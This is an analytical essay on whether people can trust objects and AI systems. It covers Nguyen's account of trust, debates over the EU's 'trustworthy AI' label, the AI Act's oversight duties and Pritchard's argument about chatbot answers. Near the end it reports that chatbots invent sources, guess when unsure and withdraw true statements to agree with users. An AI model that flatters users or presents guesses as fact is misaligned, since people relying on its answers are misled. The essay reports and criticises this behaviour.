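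A person who doesn't question an object can use it almost as if it were one of her own faculties. Nguyen calls this integrating it into one's agency. He needs only the ordinary observation that tools can come to feel like part of how we think and act, not the more controversial claim that a phone can literally become part of someone's mind.

Nguyen uses this to explain why objects can seem to betray us. People say their memory or their hands have betrayed them, though hands have no goodwill and make no commitments. Hands are supposed to work as parts of us, and when they shake at the wrong moment, we feel alienated from them. Nguyen considers this alienation a type of betrayal, or something very close to it. A computer mouse that starts moving the pointer by itself is disturbing in the same way, though he isn't suggesting that anyone should morally criticise the mouse. The same feeling may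 be part of what some users mean when they say a chatbot has betrayed them.

Nguyen reports that philosophers who work on trust find it bizarre to speak of being betrayed by the ground. He thinks this may be partly because most of them have led "pretty cushy lives". People who have lived through earthquakes do talk this way. Betty Berzon, one of those he quotes, wrote that it felt like "the ultimate treachery". Even if this is only a metaphor, he says, there must be a reason people use it.

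One of Nguyen's own examples is a problem for his account. He says he would be deeply annoyed if his bookshelf collapsed but would not feel betrayed, because a shelf is not integrated into what he does in the way a mouse is. But most people never think about a shelf once it is up, and they would brush aside a passing worry about it. They therefore trust the shelf by Nguyen's definition, but not by the test he takes from Baier, under which trust is present where people are willing to speak of betrayal. It seems that people can stop questioning an object without making it part of themselves, and that the integration explains the sense of betrayal. Nguyen says he is confident that the unquestioning attitude exists and much less confident about the details of his account, and that difference in confidence seems justified.

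### Blaming the makers

A simpler explanation of these feelings is that people who feel betrayed by a device are really angry with whoever made it. Nguyen attributes this view to the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. *Epistemically engineered environments* (Goldberg, 2017) is mainly about knowledge and what happens when people believe what an instrument shows them. Goldberg argues that these people depend on social practices that entitle them to expect certain things of the instrument's designers and manufacturers. If a gauge gives a wrong reading, it matters whether the makers failed to do what users could rightly expect of them. He adds that there may be similar expectations about maintenance, for example that people will wind their watches and notice when their clocks have stopped.

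Nguyen has several replies. Nobody designed the ground, so nobody can be the real target when it gives way. Some technologies, such as those based on machine learning, are now beyond their makers' ability to understand or control. And climbers deciding whether to trust an old rope may have no doubts about the manufacturer but still need to know what has happened to the rope since it left the factory.

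The example of the old rope is a good reply to a view that mentions only manufacturers, but Goldberg's remarks about maintenance weaken it. If a climbing gym lends out a rope it should have thrown away, the climber who falls has someone to blame. The reply works better when she owns the rope and has maintained it herself. If it snaps, she may have nobody else to blame, yet she may still feel that the rope has failed her. The reply about machine learning is less persuasive, because people can reasonably blame a company for selling them a product it did not understand.

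Blame can also fall on the user. In the Prindle Institute's podcast interview *Thinking about Trust with C. Thi Nguyen*, the host says she might still blame someone who turned up late because of a faulty online calendar. Nguyen replies that his intuitions are mixed. He thinks building other people's technology into ourselves is so new that we have not yet worked out whom to blame when it goes wrong.

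### The ladder and the hinge

Tallant (2019), in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, agrees with Nguyen that people really do trust inanimate objects, for instance when they trust a ladder to hold their weight. He thinks this is a problem for the mainstream accounts, which rule out such trust or ignore it. In his title, and later with the strangers in the desert, he also usefully separates whether someone trusts from whether they ought to. Suppose a man shouts at a broken ladder because he believes that it owed him better. He is wrong about ladders, but he could still have trusted this one, just as people can trust a swindler. The experienced climber has stopped thinking about her rope without making the mistake of believing that it owes her anything.

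Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, goes further and rejects defining trust as reliance with something added. She starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, which discusses propositions that we do not normally test because testing anything else depends on them. One such proposition is that the earth has existed for a very long time. A historian who seriously doubted it could not treat an old charter as evidence of anything. Wittgenstein compares these propositions to hinges, which must stay in place for a door to turn.

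Coliva calls our attitude towards them "hinge trust", a basic stance of unquestioning reliance that she thinks we also take towards parents, textbooks, our own senses and ordinary objects. A child has to accept what adults tell her before she can learn what counts as a good reason for believing anyone, so we cannot always wait for evidence of trustworthiness before we trust. Goodwill and commitments matter in particular relationships, such as friendship or marriage, but Coliva does not think that they, or a readiness to feel betrayed, are part of trust itself. She might trust her daughter to put the pasta water on, for example, and feel no resentment if the daughter forgets, since dinner will only be ten minutes late.

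Coliva agrees with Nguyen that we can trust objects, but she would describe his muddy field case differently. She gives the example of someone who has to drive a car that she knows is faulty. Nguyen would say that the driver relies on the car without trusting it. Coliva says that the driver does neither, and is simply using the car and risking a breakdown. On Holton's definition, the driver does rely on the car if she has told her employer that she will be in by nine and has planned her morning around that. The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "reliance". Everyone can accept that a driver who starts the car without a thought differs from one who listens anxiously to the engine.

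### When it is warranted to stop questioning

Coliva treats trust as the normal condition and distrust as a departure from it, as illness is from health. Only repeated or serious failures under normal conditions justify distrust. You have reason to distrust your eyes if they keep misleading you in good light, but not if they mislead you in a dark room. She also accepts that people should sometimes begin by neither trusting nor distrusting. Parents hiring a babysitter for a one-year-old, for example, should check references first, even if they have no reason to suspect the babysitter, because so much is at stake.

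A second-hand climbing rope seems more like the babysitter than the ground. Coliva's argument about children shows that people must trust something before they can check anything, but not that an adult who knows how to inspect a rope should skip the inspection.

Nguyen warns that the unquestioning attitude is efficient because it removes checks, which also makes it dangerous. He describes a technological kind of gullibility, in which people eagerly build each new device into their lives without considering how it may change them. Someone who buys a fitness tracker, for example, may start exercising for the sake of its daily scores. Coliva defines gullibility more narrowly, as ignoring or playing down signs that someone or something is untrustworthy. The people Nguyen describes may not have seen any such signs. Nguyen's broader definition seems better suited to software, which can change after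 people have stopped paying attention to it.

A rope is close to an ideal example of something a person can trust without questioning it. It has one main job, it changes mostly through wear, and the climber can inspect it on the ground and then stop thinking about it while she climbs. Doubting it again halfway up would mostly distract her. This is consistent with Nguyen's account, since people can come to trust something by checking it first.

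An online calendar is a slightly weaker case. Nguyen trusts his more than his own memory, and will join a meeting he doesn't remember arranging because it is in the calendar. Ordinarily the calendar shows only what he or somebody else has entered. But the company that runs it can change the software without his noticing, and he also takes the absence of an alert to mean that he is free. If an entry disappears, he may not find out until someone calls to ask where he is. That risk is acceptable for most meetings, though a patient might sensibly write down the date of an operation somewhere else.

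Chatbots are a harder case than simple tools. Boyd (2024), in *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?*, argues that we can stop thinking about an alarm clock because we have every reason to believe it will do "all and only" what we have told it to do. We can't predict a chatbot's answers in the same way, because it is useful largely for telling us things we didn't know. Boyd thinks a chatbot is more like a person in this respect, but lacks the good intentions that would let us trust it as we trust people.

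Unpredictable answers can't be the whole difficulty, though. People can't predict a thermometer's reading either, but few question it, because they can predict that it will be roughly right. Chatbots sometimes make things up, and an invented answer can look just like a correct one, so someone who wants to stop thinking about a chatbot's reliability has no obvious equivalent of running the rope through her hands before the climb. People do sometimes stop checking AI systems, even in medicine, but this shows only that an unquestioning attitude is easy to fall into.

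Boyd suggests that people might trust a chatbot for a different reason, namely that it has no intentions and so cannot intend to deceive them. He mentions a study in which people believed conspiracy theories less strongly after talking to a chatbot, and thinks this may be partly because they saw it as neutral. But he points out that a chatbot can only be as neutral as the material it draws on. A lack of bad intentions is also a weak reason to believe something, because an object without intentions, such as a stopped clock, can still give wrong information.

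People trust something *to do* a particular thing, so Nguyen's definition does not require a single attitude towards everything a chatbot does. A user could reasonably stop questioning whether a chatbot will correct her spelling and still look up every date it gives her.

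## The European guidelines for trustworthy AI: whether the phrase makes sense

A user who no longer checks a chatbot's spelling corrections trusts it in Nguyen's sense, whether or not it deserves her trust. In April 2019, a group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission set out what they thought an AI system must be like to deserve trust, in a document called *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines had no legal force, but they influenced the EU's later law on AI. In *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, Freiman (2022) links the spread of the phrase "trustworthy AI" to the group's first draft.

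The group began with four principles. AI should respect human autonomy, avoid harm, be fair and be "explicable", which means that people should be able to find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it reached a decision. It then turned these principles into seven practical requirements:

- human control over the system
- technical robustness and safety
- protection of privacy and careful handling of data
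- openness about how the system works
- fair treatment of different groups of people
- benefit to society and the environment
- accountability for what the system does

Suppose a bank uses AI to score people who apply for loans. The requirements are roughly that staff can overrule a score, that the system works properly and is hard to fool, and that the bank looks after applicants' data. Applicants should be able to learn that a machine scored them and on what basis, and the system should not treat some groups unfairly. The bank should also consider the system's wider effects, and someone should answer for its mistakes.

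Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, criticised the guidelines within days. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also thought the guidelines were vague and ignored long-term risks, and that the talk of trustworthy AI was really about developing future markets. He still considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject.

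Freiman separates Metzinger's criticism of the group from his criticism of the concept. The two are independent, since whether a phrase makes sense doesn't depend on whether companies exploit it or well-meaning people adopt it. Metzinger does give one argument that seems to concern the concept, which is that good, robust AI would only help an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively. That is true, and it shows that robustness is not enough. But the group also requires privacy and accountability, so a surveillance system that worked perfectly for a dictator would fail its requirements.

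### Ryan's argument

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, gives a much fuller argument for Metzinger's conclusion. Ryan divides theories of trust into three families. Affective accounts, such as Baier's, require goodwill. Normative accounts concern what the trusted party ought to do, and rational accounts treat trust as a prediction. All of them agree that a person who trusts is confident in the other party, believes it competent, and is vulnerable to what it does. A passenger in a driverless car can meet all these conditions. The argument therefore depends on what else trust requires:

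1. Nothing can be trustworthy unless people can trust it.
2. On affective accounts, the trusted party must act from goodwill and be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. AI has no feelings, so nothing can move it in this way.
3. On normative accounts, the trusted party must be responsible for what it does, so that people can appropriately blame it for a breach of trust. AI cannot be responsible for what it does.
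4. On rational accounts, trusting is predicting that the other party will do something, whatever its motive. People can trust AI in this sense, but the accounts describe only reliance.
5. Therefore AI can be reliable, but it cannot be trustworthy.

Ryan was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. Chatbots and AI agents now do a much wider range of tasks, but that alone does not refute the argument, which depends on whether AI has feelings and can be held responsible.

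Ryan accepts that engineers might give a system something like motives, or program it to imitate emotion. But if the system cannot consciously feel anything, Ryan thinks, nothing matters to it, including whether someone is counting on it. It would be hard to prove that no AI system feels anything, though few people would want to base their trust on a guess that one does. The claim that trust depends on the other party's feelings is more doubtful. Jones later dropped goodwill from her own account and required only that the trusted party treat someone's dependence as a compelling reason to act. It is unclear whether a system that felt nothing could do that.

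The premise about responsibility seems right for present systems, but Ryan's main argument doesn't quite establish it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had claimed that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that a carmaker could not simply dismiss a crash caused by a fault in its car's decision-making. That shows that the carmaker is responsible, but the car might be responsible too, just as a hospital and a surgeon can both be responsible for the same operation. A better reason is that blaming the car seems to have little point. Engineers can repair its software by retraining it after a crash, but the car can't understand a complaint and try to make amends, as a surgeon can.

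Ryan draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill in claiming that rational accounts describe only reliance. O'Neill observes that competent people with the same evidence should judge someone's reliability similarly, but may still differ in whether they trust him. However, they may also differ in whether they *rely* on him, because one of them has more to lose. O'Neill adds that people can trust those with poor records, as when enemies make peace. But the enemies may only be relying on each other, like the climber who uses a doubtful rope because she has no other way down. The blackmailer better supports Ryan's premise, since he can predict his victim's behaviour without trusting her.

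Ryan also assumes that the three families cover every kind of trust, and Nguyen's account does not fit easily into any of them. Ryan would probably call an unquestioning attitude towards AI misplaced trust, the label the paper gives to the "quasi-trust" that people may feel towards robots that seem like social beings. But a climber who has inspected her rope and stopped thinking about it has not misplaced her trust. Ryan's conclusion is therefore plausible for trust that someone can betray, which is the kind most philosophers have in mind, but it does not follow for every kind.

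Even betrayal is a slightly awkward test of trust. Ryan discusses an example in which the philosopher Herman Tavani imagines that his robot chauffeur refuses to drive through a red light when his wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani says that he would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to say the robot had betrayed him, because its programming left it no choice. Ryan takes this to show that Tavani had merely relied on the robot. But in her original remark, Baier treats being let down as a sign of trust, and disappointment as the sign of reliance. Tavani's feeling might still be a mistake, and Ryan thinks it is.

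People can still trust the organisations that use AI. In Ryan's example, an eBay customer can trust the company to deal with fraud while merely relying on its website and recommendation software. Ryan would like policymakers to speak of "reliable AI" and concentrate on making the organisations trustworthy.

### What harm the word might do

Ryan thinks calling AI trustworthy is harmful because it undermines the value of trust between people, encourages us to think of machines as human, and diverts responsibility from the people who make and use them.

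The first of these is the least convincing, since people have long spoken of trustworthy maps and trusty swords without obvious harm to friendship. The worry about treating machines as human is more serious for AI than for maps, because a chatbot can apologise. As for responsibility, courts can hold a company liable for a product however it is advertised, and the expert group listed accountability among its requirements. But a company might well prefer its customers to be angry with the software, and the word "trustworthy" would do most harm where customers have to work out for themselves whom to complain to.

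### Obligations that come from a function

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, take the opposite approach to Ryan. They assume that some AI systems are more trustworthy than others, and conclude that theories requiring goodwill or good character are too closely modelled on humans. They also criticise lists like the expert group's, because a list does not explain why a property belongs on it.

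Simion and Kelp first consider extending Hawley's account, on which trustworthy people keep their commitments. Perhaps a system that diagnoses cancer is "committed" to doing whatever its designers intended. But suppose they designed it so badly that it can't recognise even the simplest, most common tumours. It still does everything its design requires, so on this account it would be just as trustworthy as a system that finds those tumours. One could reply that any cancer-diagnosis system is committed to finding common tumours because of the kind of thing it is. Simion and Kelp answer that only particular products have designs, not the general kind, so the commitment still has no source.

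On their own account, to be trustworthy is to have a strong disposition to meet one's obligations, and an artefact's obligations come from its functions. A *design function* comes from what the designer intended. An *etiological function* comes from the history of that kind of thing. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood benefited our ancestors and helps explain why there are still hearts. Knives have the function of cutting for the same kind of reason. When the two kinds of function conflict, the etiological one takes priority.

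This gives the right answer about the badly designed system. People keep making cancer-diagnosis systems because such systems find tumours, so this one has an obligation to find them, whatever its designers had in mind. It doesn't, so it is less trustworthy than a system that does. How good a system must be before people can simply call it "trustworthy" depends on the context, including the speaker's interests. A patient and a hospital manager may care about different parts of what it does.

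The account also gives a reason for including or leaving out items on a list. A credit-scoring system probably has an obligation to be explainable, because people need to know why the bank turned them down to improve their chances next time. Simion and Kelp think that a diagnostic system need not explain much to patients, who would understand little of the explanation. That seems hasty, since the patient's doctor may need the explanation.

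One objection is that this stretches the word "obligation". A heart ought to pump blood only in the sense that a kettle ought to boil water, and we don't resent a kettle that fails to. Simion and Kelp can accept this, because they do not claim that machines have moral duties. But trustworthiness in their sense is then close to reliability at the right job. This differs from reliability in general, since a system that reliably crashes whenever it is given a scan showing a tumour is useless, but it is not the difference between trust and reliance that interested Baier. The account is also less informative about a completely new kind of system, which has no history and so can be judged only by its designers' intentions. The problem of bad design then returns.

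A different objection is that the account works well for cancer diagnosis systems only because their function is to represent something accurately. Many systems have other functions. YouTube's recommendation software, for example, exists largely because it keeps people watching. If that function creates obligations, a recommender that holds viewers' attention with conspiracy theories could be perfectly trustworthy, which is absurd. Simion and Kelp could avoid this by counting only functions that involve accuracy, but then their account would class too many systems as untrustworthy. A program that writes computer code could never be trustworthy, because its code is supposed to be useful rather than to represent anything.

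Since they explain etiological functions partly by the benefits a thing brings, they could reply that only benefits to the people who depend on a system create the relevant obligations. A coding system benefits the programmer when its code runs, so it could be trustworthy. Holding a viewer's attention mainly benefits YouTube and its advertisers, so it would not make the recommender trustworthy for the viewer. They could also use their point about context to say that the recommender is trustworthy for an advertiser but not for a parent.

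These answers help, but they don't settle every case. Viewers often enjoy the videos, and their enjoyment partly explains why the recommender exists. Credit scoring is harder still. A bank uses it to reduce defaults, and a system can do this very well overall while making more mistakes about a small minority. The bank keeps the system because it is accurate for most applicants. The claim that the system still has an obligation to the minority seems to require a view about how banks ought to treat people, and we can't get that view from the history of credit scoring.

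### Roles in a social practice

One proposal keeps the idea that trustworthiness means meeting obligations but bases an AI system's obligations on its role in a social practice, such as lending or medical diagnosis. The system gains this role when it takes over part of a job that people used to do, and it does not need to be conscious or morally responsible to have it. Its obligations come from the norms that *should* govern the role, once we take into account how the system's arrival changes the practice.

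Diagnosis, for example, both identifies diseases and helps patients understand their situation well enough to consent to treatment. A system that finds tumours may not need to explain its findings as long as a doctor understands the case and can talk it through with the patient. But if doctors leave so much to the system that they no longer understand the cases themselves, nobody can give the patient a proper explanation. The system then acquires an obligation to provide one, even though its software has not changed.

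This handles the biased credit score better than an appeal to function, because a bank should treat minority applicants fairly whether or not fairness explains why it uses the software. But it requires us to know already how banks and hospitals ought to behave, and we can't always rely on the norms people actually follow, because some practices are unjust. Ryan could also accept everything in the diagnosis example and say that the obligation is the hospital's, which it can meet by training its doctors or buying different software. A patient with a complaint would probably see it that way.

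### Keeping the word

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, defend the phrase by asking what it is for. They object that existing theories make "trustworthy AI" nonsense if trust requires motives or moral obligations, and make "trustworthy" mean little more than "reliable" if trust is only a matter of evidence about performance. They count as the second kind of theory a view on which a doctor trusts a medical system once she relies on it without continuing to gather information about how well it works. This view resembles Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, and they doubt that a lack of monitoring is enough to separate trust from reliance.

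They point out that only one of the expert group's seven requirements, technical robustness and safety, directly concerns how well a system performs. The rest are mostly about ethical choices that people make when they design and use it. In their view, "trustworthy" is useful because it covers these choices as well as reliability. They therefore propose two concepts, one for trust between people and one for trust in AI. In both cases, the person who trusts is vulnerable, and trust requires more than reliability. Between people, the additional element may be a moral obligation, while for AI it includes fairness, transparency and respect for users' autonomy.

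Their main example is software that detects skin cancer. Some of these systems do as well as doctors or better in tests, but researchers have found that some do significantly worse on dark skin. This example does not fully support their case, because such a system is unreliable for patients with dark skin, and a proper statement of its reliability would include that condition. A better example would be a detector that was equally accurate for everyone but whose owner secretly sold the patients' photographs. Patients would have good reason to avoid it even though it was reliable for all of them.

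So "reliable AI" would leave out much of what the expert group wanted, but that does not show that "trustworthy" is the best word for the rest. Zanotti and colleagues admit that one could use a different term for AI, or treat "trustworthy AI" as a metaphor, in which case the objection that the phrase is nonsense would no longer hold. Their own solution is coherent, but under it the same word requires goodwill or moral commitment in one use and good data protection in another, and many readers of an official document will not know that.

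### Whether reliability is enough

Some philosophers argue that engineers have no need to aim for a machine with a real sense of right and wrong, because even if they could build one, it would not help the people who use AI to make decisions.

A county in Pennsylvania introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016. When someone phones to report that a child may be in danger, the tool uses public records to give the case a score of up to 20. A high enough score normally leads to an investigation. In other cases a call screener decides, with the score as one piece of evidence. The screener, the child and the parents are all vulnerable because the score may be wrong. The screener most needs to know whether to follow the score in the particular case she is handling.

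A moral sense in the machine would not help the screener judge whether its score is right. People may be good or bad at estimating risk whether or not they have a conscience. If the machine had emotions and reported that it was afraid for the child, the screener would still have to find out why. It would be more useful for the tool to give its main reasons and a second figure showing how likely its score is to be right, which it can do without understanding right and wrong. It might report, for instance, that a parent's recent drug charge raised the score, and what the score would have been without it.

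On this view, trusting someone's character is mainly useful when there is no record of how well they do the task. If your partner has never cut anyone's hair, you may still let him cut yours because you know he will be careful and stop if it goes badly. Developers can test a machine-learning system on thousands of cases where they already know the answer, so its users do not have to trust its character.

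But the second figure has to be accurate. Statisticians call a system *calibrated* if, for example, about 80 per cent of its predictions turn out to be right when it gives them an 80 per cent chance. Calibration alone is not enough. If one call in ten concerns a child in serious danger, a tool that reports a 10 per cent risk for every call is calibrated but does not help the screener decide which child to visit. The tool must also give higher figures to the more dangerous cases.

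The "known answers" are also a problem, because the Allegheny tool predicts whether child-welfare services will later become involved with a family, not whether someone is harming the child. If officials watch poor families more closely, the tool may predict involvement very reliably and still be unfair to those families. A reliability figure would help the screener judge the prediction, but it would not reveal this unfairness. The argument shows that a machine can be useful without a conscience, but not that reliability is all that matters, particularly to the parents, who never see either figure.

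### What the label tells the public

Even if experts can give "trustworthy AI" a sensible meaning, most people will see only the label. "Trustworthy" normally describes people, so applying it to a technology may lead the public to think that the technology itself is honest. Critics make the same complaint about "responsible AI", a phrase used in Chinese and Indian government guidelines, because it may lead people to think that the technology can take the blame.

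The critics expect several bad effects. People might direct their anger at a system and overlook the company that let them down. They might also suffer the avoidable pain of feeling betrayed when a machine has merely broken. Companies would have a reason to make their products *seem* trustworthy, for instance by giving them a more human manner, which may be cheaper than improving them.

These effects are plausible, but the evidence is indirect, coming mostly from research on how people respond to humanlike machines rather than from experiments that compare labels. Officials also have some reason to use familiar words even when they are imprecise, as they do when they speak of "drugs and alcohol" although alcohol is a drug. But changing the label would take little effort. The critics suggest that governments and companies promise to be *trustworthy about AI*. This phrase covers privacy and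 fairness, which "reliable AI" does not, and makes clear who is making the promise.

### What the law requires

Freiman predicted in 2022 that people would keep using "trustworthy AI" whatever philosophers said, and so far they have. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 "to foster trustworthy AI in Europe", according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Act bans some uses of AI and places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones, such as credit scoring, recruitment and robot-assisted surgery.

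Most of those heavier duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. They were delayed because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. A system on the market before the relevant date will come under the Act only if its maker significantly changes its design afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule. A hospital could therefore keep using an older diagnostic system that never had to meet these requirements. Other parts of the Act already apply, including the duty to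 tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

Human oversight is among the postponed duties. Article 14 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to supply high-risk systems that overseers can understand the limits of, disregard or reverse the output of, and stop. The systems must also be supplied in a way that enables overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. The duty therefore falls first on the company that supplies the system, rather than on the doctor or loan officer who uses it. Organisations that use high-risk systems must choose competent overseers. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the amendment kept this requirement but relaxed the more general duty to make sure that staff know enough about AI.

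The duty concerning automation bias in Article 14 is about reliance. It concerns whether an overseer accepts a system's output without using her own judgement, regardless of whether she thinks the system has goodwill or could betray her. A radiologist may think highly of a system and still examine every scan carefully, while a colleague who dislikes it may approve its findings unchecked because forty more patients are waiting. The duty is also about trust in Nguyen's sense, because an overseer who must stay alert to her own tendency to over-rely on a system cannot entirely stop thinking about whether it is reliable.

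## A factual question put to a chatbot: whether its answer can be taken on trust

Under the EU's rules, an overseer is expected to keep a system's limits in mind. People who ask a chatbot a factual question are usually in a different position, because they don't know the answer and have taken answers from other people all their lives. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that most knowledge depends on trusting other people. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, which reported how long certain short-lived particles last. No author could have done all the work alone, so each knew the result only by trusting the others. The same is true of simpler facts, such as your own date of birth, which you know only because someone told you.

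Hardwig later argued that people are right to believe an expert only if she is honest, competent and careful, and knows where her knowledge stops. A chemist who answers questions about tax law as confidently as questions about solvents is a bad person to ask about tax, even if she never lies and rarely makes a mistake in the laboratory.

### Testimony or an instrument reading

If a stranger at a station tells you that the last train leaves at 23.40, she is giving you her word, which philosophers call testimony. You can ask how she knows, and you have a complaint against her if she made the time up. If you look at the station clock, you are relying on a mechanism. The stranger is worth believing if she is sincere and knows the timetable, whereas the clock only has to keep time. It still helps to know when the clock might be wrong, for instance after a power cut.

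A chatbot answers in sentences, as the stranger does. But so does the speaking clock, a telephone service that gives the time in a recorded voice, and its callers are plainly using it as an instrument.

A chatbot is harder to think of as an instrument than a clock is, because a clock measures one thing and its errors are usually small. A clock that is two minutes slow is still useful, but if you ask a chatbot who wrote a novel, a wrong name is not approximately right. A manufacturer can also test a thermometer at a few temperatures and be fairly sure it is accurate at those in between. Testing a chatbot on a thousand questions about Roman history shows much less about how accurate it will be on drug doses.

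### Pritchard's argument

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that a chatbot's answers do not deserve trust on either view. He accepts that they are right most of the time, but thinks this isn't enough.

Pritchard thinks that to be trustworthy, an informant must at least tell us what she believes. A liar who gets her facts wrong, and so tells the truth by accident, has still betrayed us. He borrows a harder case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist schoolteacher teaches evolution very well because it is her job, though she believes none of it. Her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them. But Pritchard expects that a pupil who gave up his family's creationism because of her lessons would feel betrayed if he later discovered what she really thought, and concludes that she was not trustworthy. A chatbot is even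 further from meeting the condition, in his view, because it doesn't understand its own sentences and so, like a thermometer, has no beliefs to tell anyone.

For the remaining kind of trust, the kind people have in objects, Pritchard requires what epistemologists call *modal safety*, a term unrelated to AI safety. An outcome is modally safe if it could not easily have failed to happen. If a thrill-seeker hangs by his hands from a penthouse balcony while his neighbour watches television indoors, both may survive the evening, but only the neighbour's survival is modally safe.

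A high success rate does not guarantee modal safety, which requires that failure could not easily have happened. Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens on 99 per cent of jumps but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail every time. He thinks nobody should trust it, because every jump is a close call.

Pritchard makes the same demand of beliefs. Suppose a man with a ticket in a national lottery concludes from the odds that he must have lost. He is almost certainly right, but Pritchard says he doesn't know it, because he would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. Once he reads the result in a respected newspaper, he does know, since the newspaper takes care to print the right numbers. Before then, it would seem unreasonable for him to tear up his ticket purely because of the odds.

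The last step concerns *hallucinations*, the false statements, including invented sources, that AI models present as fact. Pritchard thinks a chatbot is neither trying to be accurate, as a mistaken expert is, nor trying to be inaccurate, as a liar is. When a user points out a false statement, the chatbot usually withdraws it at once, whereas he would expect a deceiver to stick to the story. He takes this to show "epistemic indifference", a phrase he borrows from Johan Fredrikzon. The system mostly gives true answers because its training has taught it to imitate experts, but it has no concern for the truth that would stop it from giving false ones.

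If that is right, a chatbot's answers are like the flawed parachute. Someone who believes an answer only because a chatbot gave it does not know that it is true, even if it is. Pritchard thinks people can still use chatbots. A person who checks the answer against independent evidence can come to know it, because her belief no longer depends on the chatbot alone. Similarly, he says a client can rely on a tax return from a slapdash adviser without trusting the adviser, if the adviser's boss audits his work.

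### The newsreader and the reserve parachute

The example of the creationist teacher supports less of this argument than it seems to. Lackey invented her to show that pupils can learn something from a teacher who does not believe it herself. So even if the teacher betrays her pupils, they still come to know about evolution. Similarly, a chatbot's lack of beliefs would not by itself stop its users from learning from it.

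We also do not always expect speakers to believe what they tell us. A newsreader who doubts the weather forecast she is reading out has not betrayed her viewers, because they are trusting the people who prepared it. A chatbot differs from the newsreader in that somebody in the newsroom has looked at the forecast before she reads it, while normally nobody at the AI company has looked at the answer the chatbot has just composed.

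Pritchard's argument about knowledge therefore rests on modal safety, and it is not obvious that modal safety is really different from a low probability of failure. He points out that skydivers carry a reserve parachute. In his view they do so because, with two parachutes, it could not easily happen that neither opens. But simple arithmetic would also explain it. If each parachute fails on 1 per cent of jumps, and the failures are independent, both will fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of jumps, which is 0.01 per cent. A skydiver who had never heard of modal safety would want a reserve too. (The failures may not be independent, of course. If the same careless person packed both parachutes, the true figure could be much worse.)

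Now suppose that the reserve has the same flaw as the main parachute, so that both nearly fail on every jump. The skydiver dies only if both actually fail on the same jump. If Pritchard says that this couldn't easily happen, because it is so much less likely than one failure, modal safety begins to look like nothing more than low probability. If he says that it could easily happen, then the reserve doesn't add modal safety, though any skydiver would still be very glad to have it.

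Pritchard could reply that a reserve parachute is there to deal with a particular failure, and opens when the main one fails. If a lottery ticket has won, its long odds do nothing to correct the holder's belief that it lost. A newspaper has something more like a reserve, because someone can compare the printed numbers with the official ones. This would explain why people believe the newspaper even though the chance of a misprint may well be higher than the ticket's one in tens of millions chance of winning. Whatever one decides about modal safety, I think the most useful idea in the parachute example is that it is better to depend on a process that catches its own failures. A chatbot could have part of such a process if it declined to answer when it did not have the answer.

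The difference between the two ideas also matters less to someone who has to choose without checking. Imagine two crates, each holding a hundred parachutes. In the first, every parachute has the same flaw and fails on 1 per cent of jumps. In the second, ninety-nine are perfect and one is sewn shut. A skydiver who has to grab one at random is equally likely to die whichever crate she takes it from. If she has time to inspect them, she should choose the second crate, because she can look for the one that is sewn shut.

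Chatbots are partly like the second crate, since they go wrong more often on obscure questions than on familiar ones. A good chatbot could not easily get the capital of France wrong, so by Pritchard's own standard it seems a user could learn the answer by trusting it. He might reply that her only basis is the chatbot's word, which could easily have misled her about something else. But people can learn the time from a watch that often shows the wrong date, and it is unclear why a chatbot's mistakes about minor Danish composers should prevent a user from learning the capital of France from it.

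### Whether the models are only mimics

Pritchard blames the fragility of chatbots' answers on the way they work, which he describes as mimicking human thought without thinking. Part of his evidence comes from models that describe pictures. Changing a few pixels, in a way no person would notice, can make a model that described a picture correctly get it completely wrong. Pritchard infers that the model never saw what was in the picture. The errors do show that it processes pictures differently from us, but they don't show that it can't see, since people who can see also fall for optical illusions.

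The claim about mimicry is hard to maintain for the best models of late 2026. OpenAI's announcement of a model released that September, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and says the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came second on the harder part of a test of research-level physics, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. A model can't copy the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. It may be copying ways of reasoning, but a student who copied his teachers' reasoning well enough to settle open questions would have learned to reason.

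This does not show that the models have beliefs or care whether their answers are true, nor does it make their answers to factual questions reliable. In the same report, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the factual questions it failed to answer correctly. Like the chemist with opinions on tax law, a model can be very good at reasoning but bad at recognising what it does not know.

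Pritchard's point about quick retractions is also weaker than it looks. Chatbots tend to agree with their users too readily, so they may withdraw a true statement as well as a false one. A retraction therefore reveals little about how the chatbot arrived at the original answer. Users still have a practical reason for caution, because asking "Are you sure?" is a poor way to check an answer.

### How often models guess

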